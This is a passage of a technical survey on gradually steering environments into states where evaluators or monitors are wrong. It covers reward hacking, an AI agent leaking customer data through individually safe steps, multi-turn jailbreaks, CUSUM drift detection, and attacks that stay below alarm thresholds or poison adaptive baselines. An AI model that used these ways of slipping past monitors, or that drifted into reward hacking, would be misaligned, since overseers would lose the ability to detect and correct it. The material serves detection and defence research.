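# Gradual steering of an environment into states where an evaluator is wrong

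## How a series of permitted steps can mislead an evaluator

An evaluator is any system or person whose judgement of a situation decides what happens next. Examples include a chess program estimating who is winning, a bank's fraud-scoring system, a chatbot deciding whether to refuse a request, and a doctor deciding whether a patient can go home. The best-known way to fool a learned evaluator is to alter its input slightly. For instance, changing a few pixels of an image can flip the judgement although nothing in the world has changed. An evaluator can also be misled without tampering with its input. A series of steps, each of which the rules allow, can lead to a real situation that the evaluator perceives correctly but judges wrongly. Taking such a series of steps is called steering, whether somebody does it on purpose or a system drifts into it because its training rewards the result.

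### Basic terms

Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error from rewards. The textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives the standard definitions. A state is the full situation at one moment, such as the position on a chessboard and whose turn it is, or everything both sides have written so far in a conversation. An action is what the agent does in a state, such as moving a bishop or sending a reply, and a transition rule gives the probability of each next state. A policy is the rule by which the agent picks its next action, such as "capture whenever you can" in chess. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions from the start to the present.

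A reward is a number that measures how well the agent is doing at one step. In chess, the reward comes only at the end of the game, so the agent needs another way to judge its position before then. It uses a value function, which estimates how well things will go from a given state. Formally, the value of a state is the expected sum of future rewards under a given policy, usually with distant rewards counting for less. For example, a player who gives up a queen to force checkmate passes through a state that has a high value even though a count of pieces makes it look bad.

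Many tasks, such as giving a helpful answer, have no formula for the reward, so developers collect people's ratings and fit a model that predicts them. The model's prediction is a learned reward. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, treat learned rewards, AI judges and automatic tests as evaluators that assign a number to an output. They call the difference between the true objective and that number the proxy gap.

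Reward hacking means earning high reward in a way the designer would not want. A restaurant owner does this when he notices that large portions bring in stars and lets the cooking get worse. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) cites a stricter definition by Skalse and colleagues from 2022, under which a stand-in reward is hackable if there are two policies where the one with the higher stand-in reward has the lower true reward. Multi-step reward hacking requires at least two steps together, none of which is enough alone.

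Finally, a monitor watches the agent and can raise an alarm or stop it. A per-step check looks at each action separately, as a bank does when it checks each card payment as it comes in. A trajectory monitor looks at the whole sequence of actions, like a customer who reads the month's statement and may notice twelve small payments to an unknown shop, none of which looked odd on its own.

### Where an evaluator is wrong

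V(s) is the true value of a state s, and V̂(s) is the evaluator's estimate of it. The error region is the set of states where |V̂(s) − V(s)| exceeds a chosen tolerance. A reasonable tolerance depends on how much harm an error would do, so it is smaller for a system that discharges patients than for a chess commentator.

An evaluator's errors tend to lie where it had little data. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (Liu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) uses a definition under which a stand-in reward is a good proxy if it correlates with the true reward over the states and actions visited by a reference policy, such as the behaviour of people doing the task today. Elsewhere, the two rewards may differ by any amount. A high correlation in testing therefore depends on the policy that produced the test data as well as on the evaluator.

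*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) expresses the same dependence as a formula. It defines a gap between the stand-in reward and the true reward for each state and action, then averages the size of that gap over the states a policy visits. By this measure, the same evaluator can be accurate for one policy and badly wrong for another.

An evaluator can still judge unfamiliar states correctly. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) took simulated robots trained for two-player contests and put them against opponents they had never met in training, which moved at random or not at all. These opponents won less than 1% of the time in the sumo games and a blocking game, but as often as 30% to 50% of the time in a penalty shoot-out. Someone who wants to exploit an evaluator usually has to search among unfamiliar states for the ones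 it misjudges.

### Changing the reading and changing the world

A single-input perturbation changes the evaluator's input but not the world. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) formalizes this. When the true state is s, an adversary shows the agent a false state ν(s), chosen from a limited set B(s) of states close to s. The agent chooses its action based on ν(s), but the next state depends on that action and the true state s. The paper gives the example of a car with a GPS error. The error doesn't move the car, but the car plans its route from the wrong position and may drive into a wall.

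Current work keeps this framing. *Toward Adversarially Robust World Models* (Rathbun, Nöther and colleagues, 2026) studies networks that predict how a robot's surroundings will change. The attacker can shift each pixel value in the camera image by at most a fixed budget ε, and tries to make the network encode the image as though it showed a different state, so that any planner relying on the network plans from the wrong state. By definition, the attacker cannot change the true state, and harm occurs only when the robot acts on the false encoding.

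Steering changes the state itself, through transitions that the environment permits, and the evaluator reads that state accurately. Zhang and colleagues make the same point about two-player games, where both sides see the true state and the opponent's action can change it. Only the rules of the game limit the opponent's behaviour, however strange it looks. Images built to fool a classifier normally have to pass for the original, but *Red Teaming with Mind Reading* (2022) notes that research on opponents in reinforcement learning never adopted such a requirement.

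To defend against a perturbation, a defender has to bound how far the estimate can move when the reading moves by ε, whereas defending against steering requires showing that no state in the error region can be reached from the start within T permitted steps. If even one such state is reachable, steering can succeed. Making each step smaller only raises the number of steps needed.

Zhang and colleagues prove that the worst loss from false readings stays below a constant times the largest change in the agent's behaviour between a state and its permitted neighbours. False readings can therefore do little harm to an agent that reacts smoothly to its input. The theorem compares the agent's results with and without false readings, so it doesn't limit losses that occur when the readings are true.

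Recovering from steering also differs from recovering from a perturbation. *Revisable by Design* (2026) separates an agent's epistemic state, meaning its context and beliefs, from the world state that its actions have changed. An operator can always roll back the epistemic state by deleting part of the context, but may be unable to repair the world state. A perturbation at first corrupts only beliefs, so a clean second reading corrects them. After steering, a second reading produces the same wrong estimate because the first reading was already accurate.

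### A worked example

Suppose the states are the whole numbers from 0 to 20 and each step moves at most 1 up or down. The true value is V(s) = s up to state 10 and V(s) = 20 − s beyond it, so it rises and then falls, much as a medicine helps up to a certain dose and then does harm. The designers fitted their evaluator only on states 0 to 10. It learned the rule V̂(s) = s, which is correct for all of those states, and it applies that rule everywhere. An agent starts at 0 and moves up one state at a time.

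| Steps taken | Estimate | True value | Error | Last change in estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 12 | 12 | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| 14 | 14 | 6 | 8 | 1 |
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 1 |

The first attacker to consider can only falsify the reading. Misreading the state by 1 shifts the estimate by at most 1, so creating an error of 8 inside the familiar range would require falsifying the reading by at least 8. Any sensible limit on the attacker's budget rules that out, so the evaluator is robust by the usual standard.

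Fourteen ordinary steps produce the same error of 8. The error is zero for the first ten steps. After that, each step raises the estimate by 1 and lowers the true value by 1, so the error at state s is 2(s − 10). With a tolerance of 4, the error region starts at state 13.

A per-step check that flags any one-step change in the estimate above 2 would never be triggered, since every change is exactly 1. Lowering the threshold does not help, because a check strict enough to flag the step from 13 to 14 would also flag the step from 3 to 4, which is harmless but changes the estimate by the same amount. The two steps differ in their starting positions.

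The example also shows that a good test score can mean little. If the numbers are treated as rewards and the reference policy wanders between 0 and 10, the stand-in and the true reward have a correlation of exactly 1. Liu and colleagues prove a lower bound on how much the true reward improves when an agent trains on a correlated stand-in, but the theorem covers only policies that stay within the states the reference policy visits, so it doesn't apply to an agent that walks to 14.

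The example makes it unrealistically easy for a defender to detect states outside the evaluator's data. The 21 states lie on a line, so anyone who knows that the data stopped at state 10 can set a monitor to raise an alarm at state 11. Board positions and conversations don't lie on a line with a clear cutoff. Almost every long conversation is new, so a monitor that raised an alarm at every new state would do so constantly.

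In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) describe a more realistic case, in which an AI agent with access to email is asked to summarise customer feedback and share it with the team. The agent searches the customer database, reads emails that contain personal details, saves the material to a working file and sends it, including raw customer data, through an external email service. Dhodapkar and Pishori define safety drift as a sequence of actions that each count as safe in their immediate context but together break a safety rule. They argue that a check on single actions "fundamentally cannot detect" this. That seems too strong for their own example, since a check that read the body of the last email might well notice the customer data. The argument holds fully when the last step contains no sign of the earlier ones. *Reassembling Distributed Risk* (2026) makes the more careful point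 that the evidence may be spread over earlier requests, tool results and the changes these caused, so a safeguard has to gather it as the task proceeds, before the next consequential action.

### Who does the steering

An opponent may steer the environment on purpose. Gleave and colleagues point out that a pedestrian cannot add noise to the pixels in a self-driving car's camera but can walk in front of it. A trader cannot falsify other people's orders but can place orders that appear in a rival program's data feed. If the rival program (the victim) is fixed, as is usual once its makers have tested and released it, its reactions are part of how the environment responds. The opponent then faces a much simpler, one-player problem, and can use standard reinforcement learning to search for an adversarial policy, which chooses moves that make this particular victim fail. Policies found this way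 have beaten Go programs that evaluated a position wrongly until it was lost.

A user can also do the steering, deliberately or not. In a multi-turn jailbreak, a person leads a language model over several turns to an answer it would refuse if asked outright. The same pattern can arise when the person isn't trying to trick the model. In May 2026, OpenAI wrote about ChatGPT conversations that touch on self-harm or harm to others, and described risk that becomes clear only over time, with signals that are subtle, spread across messages or buried in otherwise ordinary talk. The evaluator in this case is the model's own judgement of whether to answer as usual, and a person in growing distress can move the conversation, message by message, to a point where answering as usual is wrong.

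The third possibility is that training leads the judged system to do the steering itself, without any intent. In the usual course described by Wang and colleagues, higher scores go with better work early in training. Later, strong optimisation pushes the system into regions that were rare in the evaluator's training data, where the score stops tracking quality. In the example above, a learner that follows the same rule throughout, raising the estimate at each step, improves the true value for ten steps and then loses the whole gain over the next ten.

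A system can also change the data on which it is judged. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) uses "auto-induced distributional shift" to mean changes in the data caused by an algorithm's own predictions or behaviour, as when a recommender alters the mix of people who use it. The incentive to cause these changes can stay hidden, with the learner behaving as if it were absent, until a change in the training method reveals it. Longer tasks give a system more opportunity to cause such changes. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* reported that a long-running model had shown failures in internal use that the company's earlier tests had missed.

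A system that optimizes its own score drifts only towards states that the evaluator overrates. An opponent can also exploit states that the evaluator underrates, such as a position the victim wrongly thinks is lost and so abandons. A developer who removes every overestimate therefore prevents reward hacking through this drift, but their system may still lose to an opponent.

### When the harm happens and when it becomes certain

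Entering the error region does no harm until somebody acts on the evaluator's wrong estimate. The failure point is the first moment when the error causes harm. For the agent with the customer data, that is when the email goes out.

The point of no return is the last state from which the failure can still be avoided, and it may come well before the failure point. Two extra rules in the worked example show this. A buyer makes a large, unrecoverable payment as soon as the estimate reaches 14, and from state 13 onward the only permitted move is up. The failure point is then the arrival at 14, but the point of no return is 12, because the agent can still turn back at 12 and cannot at 13. An alarm at 13 would come before the payment but too late to prevent it.

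This gap also occurs in medicine. *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments* (Fatemi, Killian and colleagues, 2021) studies intensive-care patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It defines a dead-end as a state from which a bad outcome is certain whatever treatment follows. The definition formally separates a dead-end from the outcome, since a patient can remain in dead-end states for some time while doctors go on choosing treatments. The paper also singles out the states right before a dead-end as possibly the last chance to act.

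To estimate which states are dead-ends, the method gives a reward of −1 when the patient dies and 0 at every other step, with no discount for delay. The best achievable value of a state is then minus the smallest possible probability of death, so a state is a dead-end exactly when this value is −1. In hospital records, value functions trained along these lines detected serious deterioration 4 to 8 hours before the clinicians' recorded interventions. Because the records don't show what would have happened under other treatments, the method can't prove that a state is a dead-end.

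Dhodapkar and Pishori use "point of no return" more loosely, for any state from which the probability of a violation within five steps exceeds 85%. In their simulated communication tasks, an agent at the second-lowest of five risk levels already exceeded that threshold, at 85.1%. The figure reflects how the agents they ran tended to behave. Any of those agents could still have declined to send the email, so a warning at that stage could still have prevented a violation.

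## Detecting slow drift in factories and computer networks, 1954 to 2016

Factory inspectors faced a version of this problem long before anyone trained an agent. A worn filling nozzle usually puts slightly too much into every bottle, and any one of those bottles could have come from a machine in good condition. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page published a way to detect such shifts by adding up small deviations. Later theorems about his method show how early any method can detect a shift, and they also apply to the gradual steering of an environment.

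### Why a limit on single readings misses small shifts

Suppose a machine should put 500 ml into each bottle, and while it is healthy the amounts vary around that figure with a standard deviation (sigma) of 2 ml. Subtracting 500 from a measurement and dividing by 2 gives a standardised reading z. While the machine is healthy, z averages 0 and has a standard deviation of 1. A bottle with 501 ml has z = 0.5. The calculations below also assume that the readings are independent and follow a bell curve.

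The oldest check compares each reading with a fixed limit. *Beyond boundaries* (Bartroff and Tartakovsky, 2024) traces the practice to Walter Shewhart's quality-control charts of the 1920s and 1930s. The customary upper limit is three standard deviations above the mean. A reading from a healthy machine exceeds it with probability 0.00135, so a false alarm occurs on average once in 741 readings. *Cumulative Sum (CUSUM) Control Charts* (Maghsoodloo, 2013) also gives this figure.

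Now the nozzle wears and every bottle gains 1 ml, a shift of 0.5 sigma. The chance that a reading exceeds the limit rises only to 0.0062, and the first alarm takes 161 readings on average, or 536 if the shift is 0.1 sigma. A healthy machine sets off the same alarm every 741 readings on average, so with a shift that small the inspector could learn very little about the nozzle from an alarm.

Lowering the limit to 2 sigma doesn't solve this. The alarm then detects the 0.5-sigma shift after about 15 readings, but it also goes off every 44 readings on a healthy machine, so inspectors soon learn to ignore it.

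The readings do contain evidence of a small shift. The average of 100 readings has a standard deviation of only 0.1 sigma, so a shift of 0.5 sigma puts that average five standard deviations away from zero. A check on single readings discards everything before the latest one, which *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (Xie, Zou and colleagues, 2021) describes as information loss. The paper also reports that, for a given rate of false alarms, this check maximises the chance of an alarm at the very moment of the change. It suits sudden changes, such as a nozzle breaking or an attacker doing everything at once.

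### Page's running total

Page's method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. It keeps a running total G, which starts at zero and changes with each reading:

G_t = max(0, G_{t−1} + z_t − k)

The alarm goes off when G_t reaches a threshold h. The constant k is an allowance subtracted at every step so that ordinary variation doesn't build up. With k = 0.25, the readings 0.6, −0.4, 1.2 and 0.4 give totals of 0.35, 0, 0.95 and 1.10. The second total is 0 instead of −0.30 because the formula replaces negative totals with zero.

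On a healthy machine, each step changes the total by −0.25 on average, so it keeps falling back to zero. After a shift of 0.5 sigma, the average change is +0.25, and the total climbs even if no single reading is unusual.

Without the floor at zero, 1,000 healthy readings would leave the total near −250, and a shift of 0.5 sigma would need another 1,000 readings just to bring it back to zero. Zhou, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Many Steps into One*, found this flaw in counters that some AI agents use to decide whether to keep trusting a stored answer. The credit an answer builds up while it is right delays, and sometimes prevents, its removal after it becomes wrong.

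The allowance k depends on the shift the inspector wants to catch. Maghsoodloo sets it halfway between the acceptable average and the unacceptable one, so k = 0.25 suits a shift of 0.5. The halfway point comes from the log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better a reading z fits the shifted machine than the healthy one. For a shift of size μ, this ratio is μ(z − μ/2), which is positive when z is above the halfway point and negative below it. The CUSUM therefore adds up evidence for the shift and restarts from zero whenever the total would become negative.

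Two numbers describe the performance of any such alarm. The false-alarm interval is the average number of steps before an alarm when nothing has changed. The detection delay is the number of steps between the start of a change and the alarm. Raising h lengthens both, so a detection delay is hard to interpret without the false-alarm interval.

### The two methods compared

David Siegmund's approximation from 1985 gives both numbers for the CUSUM. With Δ for the true shift minus k, and b = h + 1.166, the average number of steps to an alarm is

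(exp(−2Δb) + 2Δb − 1) / (2Δ²)

and b² when Δ is zero. Setting the shift to 0 gives the false-alarm interval. For k = 0.25 and h = 8, Δ is then −0.25, b is 9.166 and the result is 738 steps, almost the same as for the 3-sigma limit. The two methods therefore raise false alarms equally often, and the comparison of their delays is fair.

| True shift (sigma) | Steps to alarm, 3-sigma limit | Steps to alarm, CUSUM |
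|---|---|---|
| 0 (false alarm) | 741 | 738 |
| 0.1 | 536 | 264 |
| 0.25 | 336 | 84 |
| 0.5 | 161 | 29 |
| 1 | 44 | 11 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 |

At 0.5 sigma the CUSUM is more than five times as fast. At 3 sigma it is slightly slower, because each reading adds about 2.75 to the total, so it takes three readings to reach the threshold of 8. A factory can run both at once, but it will get somewhat more false alarms.

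Chen, Yang and Yao (2018), in *A new multivariate CUSUM chart using principal components*, compared Siegmund's approximation with simulations of 10,000 runs per setting and reported a difference of at most 2%. That holds for the small shifts that matter here, but their tables show a larger gap for big ones. For a shift of 3.5 sigma, the formula gives 1.50 steps and the simulations give about 1.73.

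Detection delays also vary widely around their average. Xie and colleagues illustrate the CUSUM with a shift of 0.1 sigma, too small to see in a plot of the readings, and their alarm comes 60 readings after the change. Siegmund's formula gives an average delay of close to 250 readings for their setting, so their example was a lucky run. When they halved the threshold, the same data produced a false alarm at reading 112, long before the change at reading 500.

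The 0.1-sigma row of the table is the most relevant to steering. The CUSUM takes 264 steps to detect this shift because its allowance of 0.25 exceeds the shift, so the total still tends to fall after the change and reaches the threshold only through a run of high readings. Retuning to k = 0.05 and h = 17.7 helps a little, cutting the delay to 207 steps while keeping the false-alarm interval at about 740. If a process reaches its point of no return 100 steps after the drift starts, either version would usually detect the drift too late.

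### The shortest possible delay

In 1971, Gary Lorden, a mathematician at the California Institute of Technology, answered the question of whether a cleverer method could do much better. Bartroff and Tartakovsky write that much of his early work on such changes grew out of collaborations with the nearby Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Lorden judged a method by its worst-case delay, meaning the average delay when the change comes at the worst possible time, after the worst possible run of earlier readings. He asked which method has the smallest worst-case delay among all those with a false-alarm interval of at least γ.

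His answer depends on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It equals the average log-likelihood ratio of a reading taken after the change, or in other words the average amount of evidence that each new reading contributes. Lorden proved that as γ grows, the smallest achievable worst-case delay approaches

log(γ) / KL divergence

and that Page's CUSUM achieves it. Part of his proof treats the CUSUM as a crowd of simple tests, one starting at every step, each of which stops when its own evidence reaches a threshold. If each test has a probability of at most 1/γ of ever stopping on healthy data, the first false alarm from the whole crowd comes after at least γ steps on average. After a real change, the test that started at that moment needs evidence of log(γ) and gains one KL divergence per step, which gives the formula.

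According to *Change-point detection for Lévy processes* (2016), George Moustakides proved in 1986 that the CUSUM solves Lorden's problem exactly, so the result no longer required γ to be large. Xie and colleagues specify that the exact result holds for a slightly modified version of the running total. So when the readings are independent and the shift is known, no method can have a shorter worst-case delay at the same rate of false alarms.

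When normally distributed readings shift by μ standard deviations, the KL divergence is μ²/2. Halving the shift therefore cuts the evidence per reading to a quarter and roughly quadruples the detection delay. With a false-alarm interval of a million steps and each CUSUM tuned to its own shift, Siegmund's formula gives a delay of 86 steps for a shift of 0.5 standard deviations and 299 steps for 0.25.

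Lorden's formula is useful for this kind of scaling but not for predicting actual delays. With a false-alarm interval of 740 steps, it gives a delay of 53 steps for the 0.5-sigma shift, but the CUSUM takes 29. For 0.1 sigma it gives 1,321, which can't be right because it is longer than the false-alarm interval. The formula becomes accurate only when the false-alarm interval is much longer than the delay.

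Because the formula contains a logarithm, a defender who knows what to look for can make false alarms much rarer with only a little extra delay. Raising h from 8 to 12.5 makes false alarms ten times rarer and lengthens the delay for the 0.5-sigma shift from 29 steps to 47. It lengthens the delay for a 0.1-sigma shift much more, from 264 steps to about 1,230. Zhou and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast for running totals with bounded scores. If the total still tends to fall after the change, the delay grows as a power of the false-alarm interval instead of its logarithm. An attacker who stays below the allowance therefore gains much more time before detection when an operator raises the threshold to reduce false alarms.

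Lorden also treated shifts of unknown size. His procedure computes the evidence for every possible size above a chosen minimum and uses the strongest evidence. To first order, it performs as well as a CUSUM designed for the true size. It needs more computation, and someone still has to set the minimum by judging which shifts are too small to matter.

Steering conflicts most with the assumption that readings are independent. An opponent chooses each step based on what has already happened, so successive readings depend on one another. Bartroff and Tartakovsky note that Tze Leung Lai extended the lower bound to dependent readings in 1998, provided that evidence accumulates at a steady average rate. An adaptive opponent has a strong incentive to break that condition. Newer methods are often still restricted to independent readings. For example, *Generalized Stochastic Approximation of the Log-Likelihood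 Ratio for Robust Sequential Change-Point Detection* (2026) makes no claim about dependent observations.

### When no test can work

If the KL divergence is zero, Lorden's delay is infinite. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, state the underlying result for a single decision between two hypotheses. The best rule compares the log-likelihood ratio with a threshold, and the KL divergence limits how small its two error rates can be. When the normal and the manipulated measurements have the same distribution, no rule beats random guessing. Researchers have designed attacks on learning agents that aim to keep the divergence close to zero.

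A shortage of time can have nearly the same effect. Suppose a monitor must decide only whether a set of readings all came from a healthy machine or all from one with a shift of 0.1 sigma. The best rule that treats both errors as equally bad is wrong 31% of the time with 100 readings and 6% of the time with 1,000. If the harm comes within the first 100 steps, no statistical method can make up for the missing readings.

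The limit depends on what the monitor records, so a defender may be able to avoid it by recording more. In the earlier example of an agent that walks from state 0 to state 20, a monitor can distinguish a harmful walk from a harmless one only if it records the agent's position as well as the changes in the estimate.

The argument extends to steering in general. If a monitor records everything the harm depends on, and steered trajectories have exactly the same distribution as normal ones, then harm is exactly as common under steering as in normal operation. Steering can therefore add harm without leaving a statistical trace only if the harm depends on something the monitor doesn't record. Improving the test on the existing measurements can't fix this, but adding the right measurement can.

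### How much damage fits below the alarm

An attacker who knows the alarm's settings can try to avoid triggering it indefinitely. Detection delay is then a poor measure, because the alarm may never go off. A defender can instead calculate how far the attacker could push the system without triggering the alarm.

The CUSUM's floor at zero can only raise its total, G, so while G stays below h, the readings over any T steps must add up to less than h + kT. With k = 0.25 and h = 8, the sum over 100 steps stays below 33, whereas a 3-sigma limit on single readings allows a sum of up to 300. Over 1,000 steps, the two bounds are 258 and 3,000.

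The threshold h therefore adds a fixed amount to the total deviation that can go undetected, while the allowance k adds more at every step. The version with k = 0.05 and h = 17.7, which has the same false-alarm interval, allows a total of less than 23 over 100 steps and less than 68 over 1,000. It allows more than the other version only over stretches shorter than about 50 steps. The better choice depends on how quickly small deviations can add up to real damage.

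Cárdenas, Amin and colleagues (2011), in *Attacks against Process Control Systems*, studied attacks on a simulated chemical reactor whose pressure had to stay below 3,000 kilopascals. The attacker falsified sensor readings, and the controller reacted to them, so the plant itself moved step by step into states its operators never intended. The detector used a model of the reactor to predict each reading and ran a CUSUM on the gap between the predicted and reported values.

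The study assumed an attacker who knew how the detector worked and stayed just below its threshold. It compared attacks that did as much as possible at once, attacks that spread a constant small error over time, and attacks that started small and grew. Because the attacks stayed below the threshold, the detector missed them. But none of them pushed the reactor's pressure past the safe limit, so an attacker had to set off the alarm to cause an unsafe pressure.

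That is a stronger assurance than a high detection rate, but a narrower one, because it depends on the reactor's safety margin and the model's accuracy. A plant that normally runs closer to its limit, or whose behaviour engineers can predict less well, might fail the same test. After an alarm, the researchers' controller switched from the suspect sensor to the model's estimate. They also checked that this switch wouldn't be dangerous if the alarm was false.

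In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) proposed a general measure of how well a detector limits an attacker who avoids detection. They reviewed earlier detectors and concluded that many did nothing to limit an attacker who adapts to them. Because the number of attacks a detector catches depends on which attacks the testers try, they instead plotted the average time between false alarms against the largest deviation per unit of time that an undetected attacker can cause. A better detector allows less deviation for the same average time between false alarms.

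They applied the measure in simulations and to real equipment, including a water-treatment testbed. Detectors that accumulate evidence across readings generally allowed less hidden damage than detectors that test each reading separately, which is consistent with the bounds above. The choice of physical model also mattered, because a model that predicts poorly makes large errors even in normal operation, and an attacker can hide manipulation among them.

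In both studies, engineers could calculate what a reading ought to be because the laws of physics tie pressure to flow and temperature. Many evaluators lack this advantage. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) proposes similar running alarms for deployed language models, but someone first has to choose a score worth accumulating.

### Baselines that move with the data

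Computer networks have no fixed normal value like the 500 ml above, because traffic grows and customers come and go. A detector that compared today's load with the load three years ago would constantly raise false alarms. Operators therefore let the detector relearn what is normal from recent data, which lets a patient attacker gradually shift what it treats as normal.

A baseline that adapts to new readings can hide a slow drift from a CUSUM. Suppose the baseline moves 5% of the way towards each new reading, and the true level rises by 0.001 sigma per step. If we ignore noise in the baseline, its lag behind the true level settles at 0.001/0.05 = 0.02 sigma, however long the drift continues. A CUSUM that measures deviations from this baseline, with k = 0.25 and h = 8, then raises an alarm about every 590 steps, compared with 740 when nothing is changing.

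Over 10,000 steps that makes 17 alarms instead of 14, a difference that could easily be due to chance, even though the level has moved by 10 sigma. With a fixed baseline, the shift would have passed 0.5 sigma at step 500, and an alarm would have followed within about 29 more steps on average, if one hadn't come already.

*ANTIDOTE* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) examined this weakness in a detector for backbone networks, which connect whole regions. The detector used principal component analysis, which finds the few patterns that account for most of the variation in a set of measurements. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together, for instance between day and night, so a few patterns describe most of it. The detector treated whatever those patterns didn't explain as suspicious.

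The attacker in the study wanted to send a flood of traffic without setting off an alarm, so the attacker added extra traffic earlier, during the period from which the detector learned. The detector used principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most. Enough extra variation along one route led the detector to treat that route's swings as normal, so the later flood left little unexplained variation to trigger an alarm. In tests on traffic data from Abilene, a research network in the United States, moderate amounts of added traffic greatly increased the chance of evading detection.

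The researchers also tested a gradual version of the attack, named after the story of the frog in slowly heated water. The detector retrained every week on data that excluded anything it had flagged. The attacker began with very little extra traffic and added more each week. Each week's detector accepted a little more than the last, so excluding flagged data did not stop the attack. The gradual attack needed far less added traffic than one confined to a single training period, and took only moderately more time.

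Here the steps change the evaluator as well as the situation it judges. The evaluator's errors were there from the beginning in the case of the agent that walked to state 14, but the network detector could start out accurate and then develop errors around the route the attacker intended to use.

Ordinary principal component analysis measures spread by the variance, in which one very large value can outweigh many ordinary ones. As a defence, Rubinstein and colleagues built a detector, also called ANTIDOTE, that used a measure of spread based on medians, which a minority of extreme values can less easily distort. They also changed the rule for setting the alarm threshold. The added traffic had little effect on the patterns that ANTIDOTE learned. Under attack, it missed far fewer floods than the original detector and kept a much better balance between misses and false alarms.

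Robust statistics such as the median protect a baseline against an attacker who controls a minority of the data, but not against drift that affects most of it. If 10 of 100 healthy readings are replaced with readings 10 sigma above the average, the average rises by about 1 sigma and the median by about 0.14 sigma. If the replacements are 1,000 sigma above the average, the average rises by about 100 sigma, but the median still rises by only about 0.14 sigma. If all 100 readings rise by 1 sigma, so does the median.

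A partial remedy is to keep an old baseline alongside the current one and measure the distance between them. In the calculation above, the moving baseline keeps the CUSUM from detecting the drift, but after 10,000 steps it lies almost 10 sigma from where it started, and a comparison with a stored copy would show this. The comparison can't show why the level moved. The drift may come from new customers or from an attacker's preparation over two years, and an operator needs information from outside the traffic data to decide which.

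## From altered observations to opponents that win by behaviour alone, 2016 to 2021

The attacker in the backbone-network study prepared gradually, over weeks. The first researchers to attack agents trained by deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network picks the actions, instead altered every image the agent received and computed each alteration separately. By 2019, others had attacked such agents by altering only a few well-chosen images, and then by altering none and simply playing as the agent's opponent.

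### Altering what the agent sees

In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (2017), Huang, Papernot and colleagues attacked trained agents that played four Atari games from screen images. They estimated how each pixel affected the network's preference for the action it rated best, then shifted every pixel slightly in the direction that weakened this preference. In many cases, a change of 0.001 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1 cut the agent's score by half or more. A change that small disappears when the picture is saved as an ordinary image file, which stores only 256 levels of brightness.

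Attacks that instead changed a few pixels by a lot usually did more damage. In Pong, one such alteration added a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball. The attacks also worked, though less well, when the attacker had no access to the victim's network and computed the alterations on a different network trained for the same game.

These experiments borrowed a method from work on image classifiers, and for a while they shaped how researchers thought about attacks on agents. In *The Faults in Our π*s*, Behzadan and Munir (2018) distinguished safety, which concerns what an agent learns to do, from security, which concerns deliberate attempts to make it fail. In their example, an attacker could force a self-driving car with a provably safe policy into a collision by tampering with its sensor readings.

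Defences against altered images have since improved. Wang (2022), in *Attacking and Defending Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies*, trained Atari agents to do as well as possible under the worst alterations that an attack algorithm could find. These agents withstood a range of such attacks better than agents with earlier defences.

### Choosing the moment and the destination

Huang and colleagues' attack treats a game as a pile of unrelated images. Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, pointed out that many of those alterations achieve nothing. In Pong, the paddle's direction hardly matters while the ball is far away, but a wrong move as the ball arrives loses the point. They measured how much a moment matters by

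c(s) = probability of the agent's most likely action − probability of its least likely action

The quantity c is the difference between the agent's highest and lowest action probabilities. It is 0.01 for an agent that chooses among three actions with probabilities 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33, and 0.86 if the probabilities are 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04. The attacker altered the image only when c reached a threshold. Across five Atari games, altering about a quarter of the images did as much damage on average as altering all of them.

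In *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017), Kos and Song found that computed alterations were about ten times as effective as random noise. They also proposed attacking only when the victim's value function was above a threshold. Their method and that of Lin and colleagues both use the victim's own outputs to find the moments when a mistake will do the most harm. Lin and colleagues expected that fewer alterations would be harder to notice, but they didn't test this against a detector. Later work has continued to look for decisive moments. For instance, *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses large language models together with a method for identifying critical states.

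Lin and colleagues called their second method the enchanting attack. The attacker picks a target state and tries to bring the agent there in H steps. A model trained on video of the game predicts the screen after a given series of actions. The attacker uses it to search for a series whose last predicted screen is close to the target, then alters the current image so that the agent takes the first action in that series. After the agent moves, the attacker plans again from the new screen, so the attack can continue after a failed alteration.

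To choose targets without bias, the researchers let the agent play to some point, saved the game, made H random moves and took the resulting screen as the target. They then restored the saved game and ran the attack. They tried values of H from 1 to 120. When H was below 40, the attack succeeded more than 70% of the time in Pong, Ms. Pac-Man and Q*bert.

It did worse in Seaquest and Chopper Command. Lin and colleagues explain that both games have several enemies that appear at random, which made the prediction model less accurate. Their measure of success probably also contributed, because it compares whole screens, so an agent could reach the right place and still fail if the enemies were somewhere else.

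The 70% figure is also hard to interpret for short horizons. A screen one random move away looks much like the current one, so an unattacked agent might often have ended up close enough to count as a success. Lin and colleagues give no success rate for unattacked agents. They also chose the targets at random, so the experiment measures control over where an agent goes but doesn't show that an attacker could bring it somewhere dangerous.

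Still, the enchanting attack does more than falsify the agent's observations, because the agent really makes the moves, and a correct image at the end of the route doesn't undo them.

### The reward function as a target

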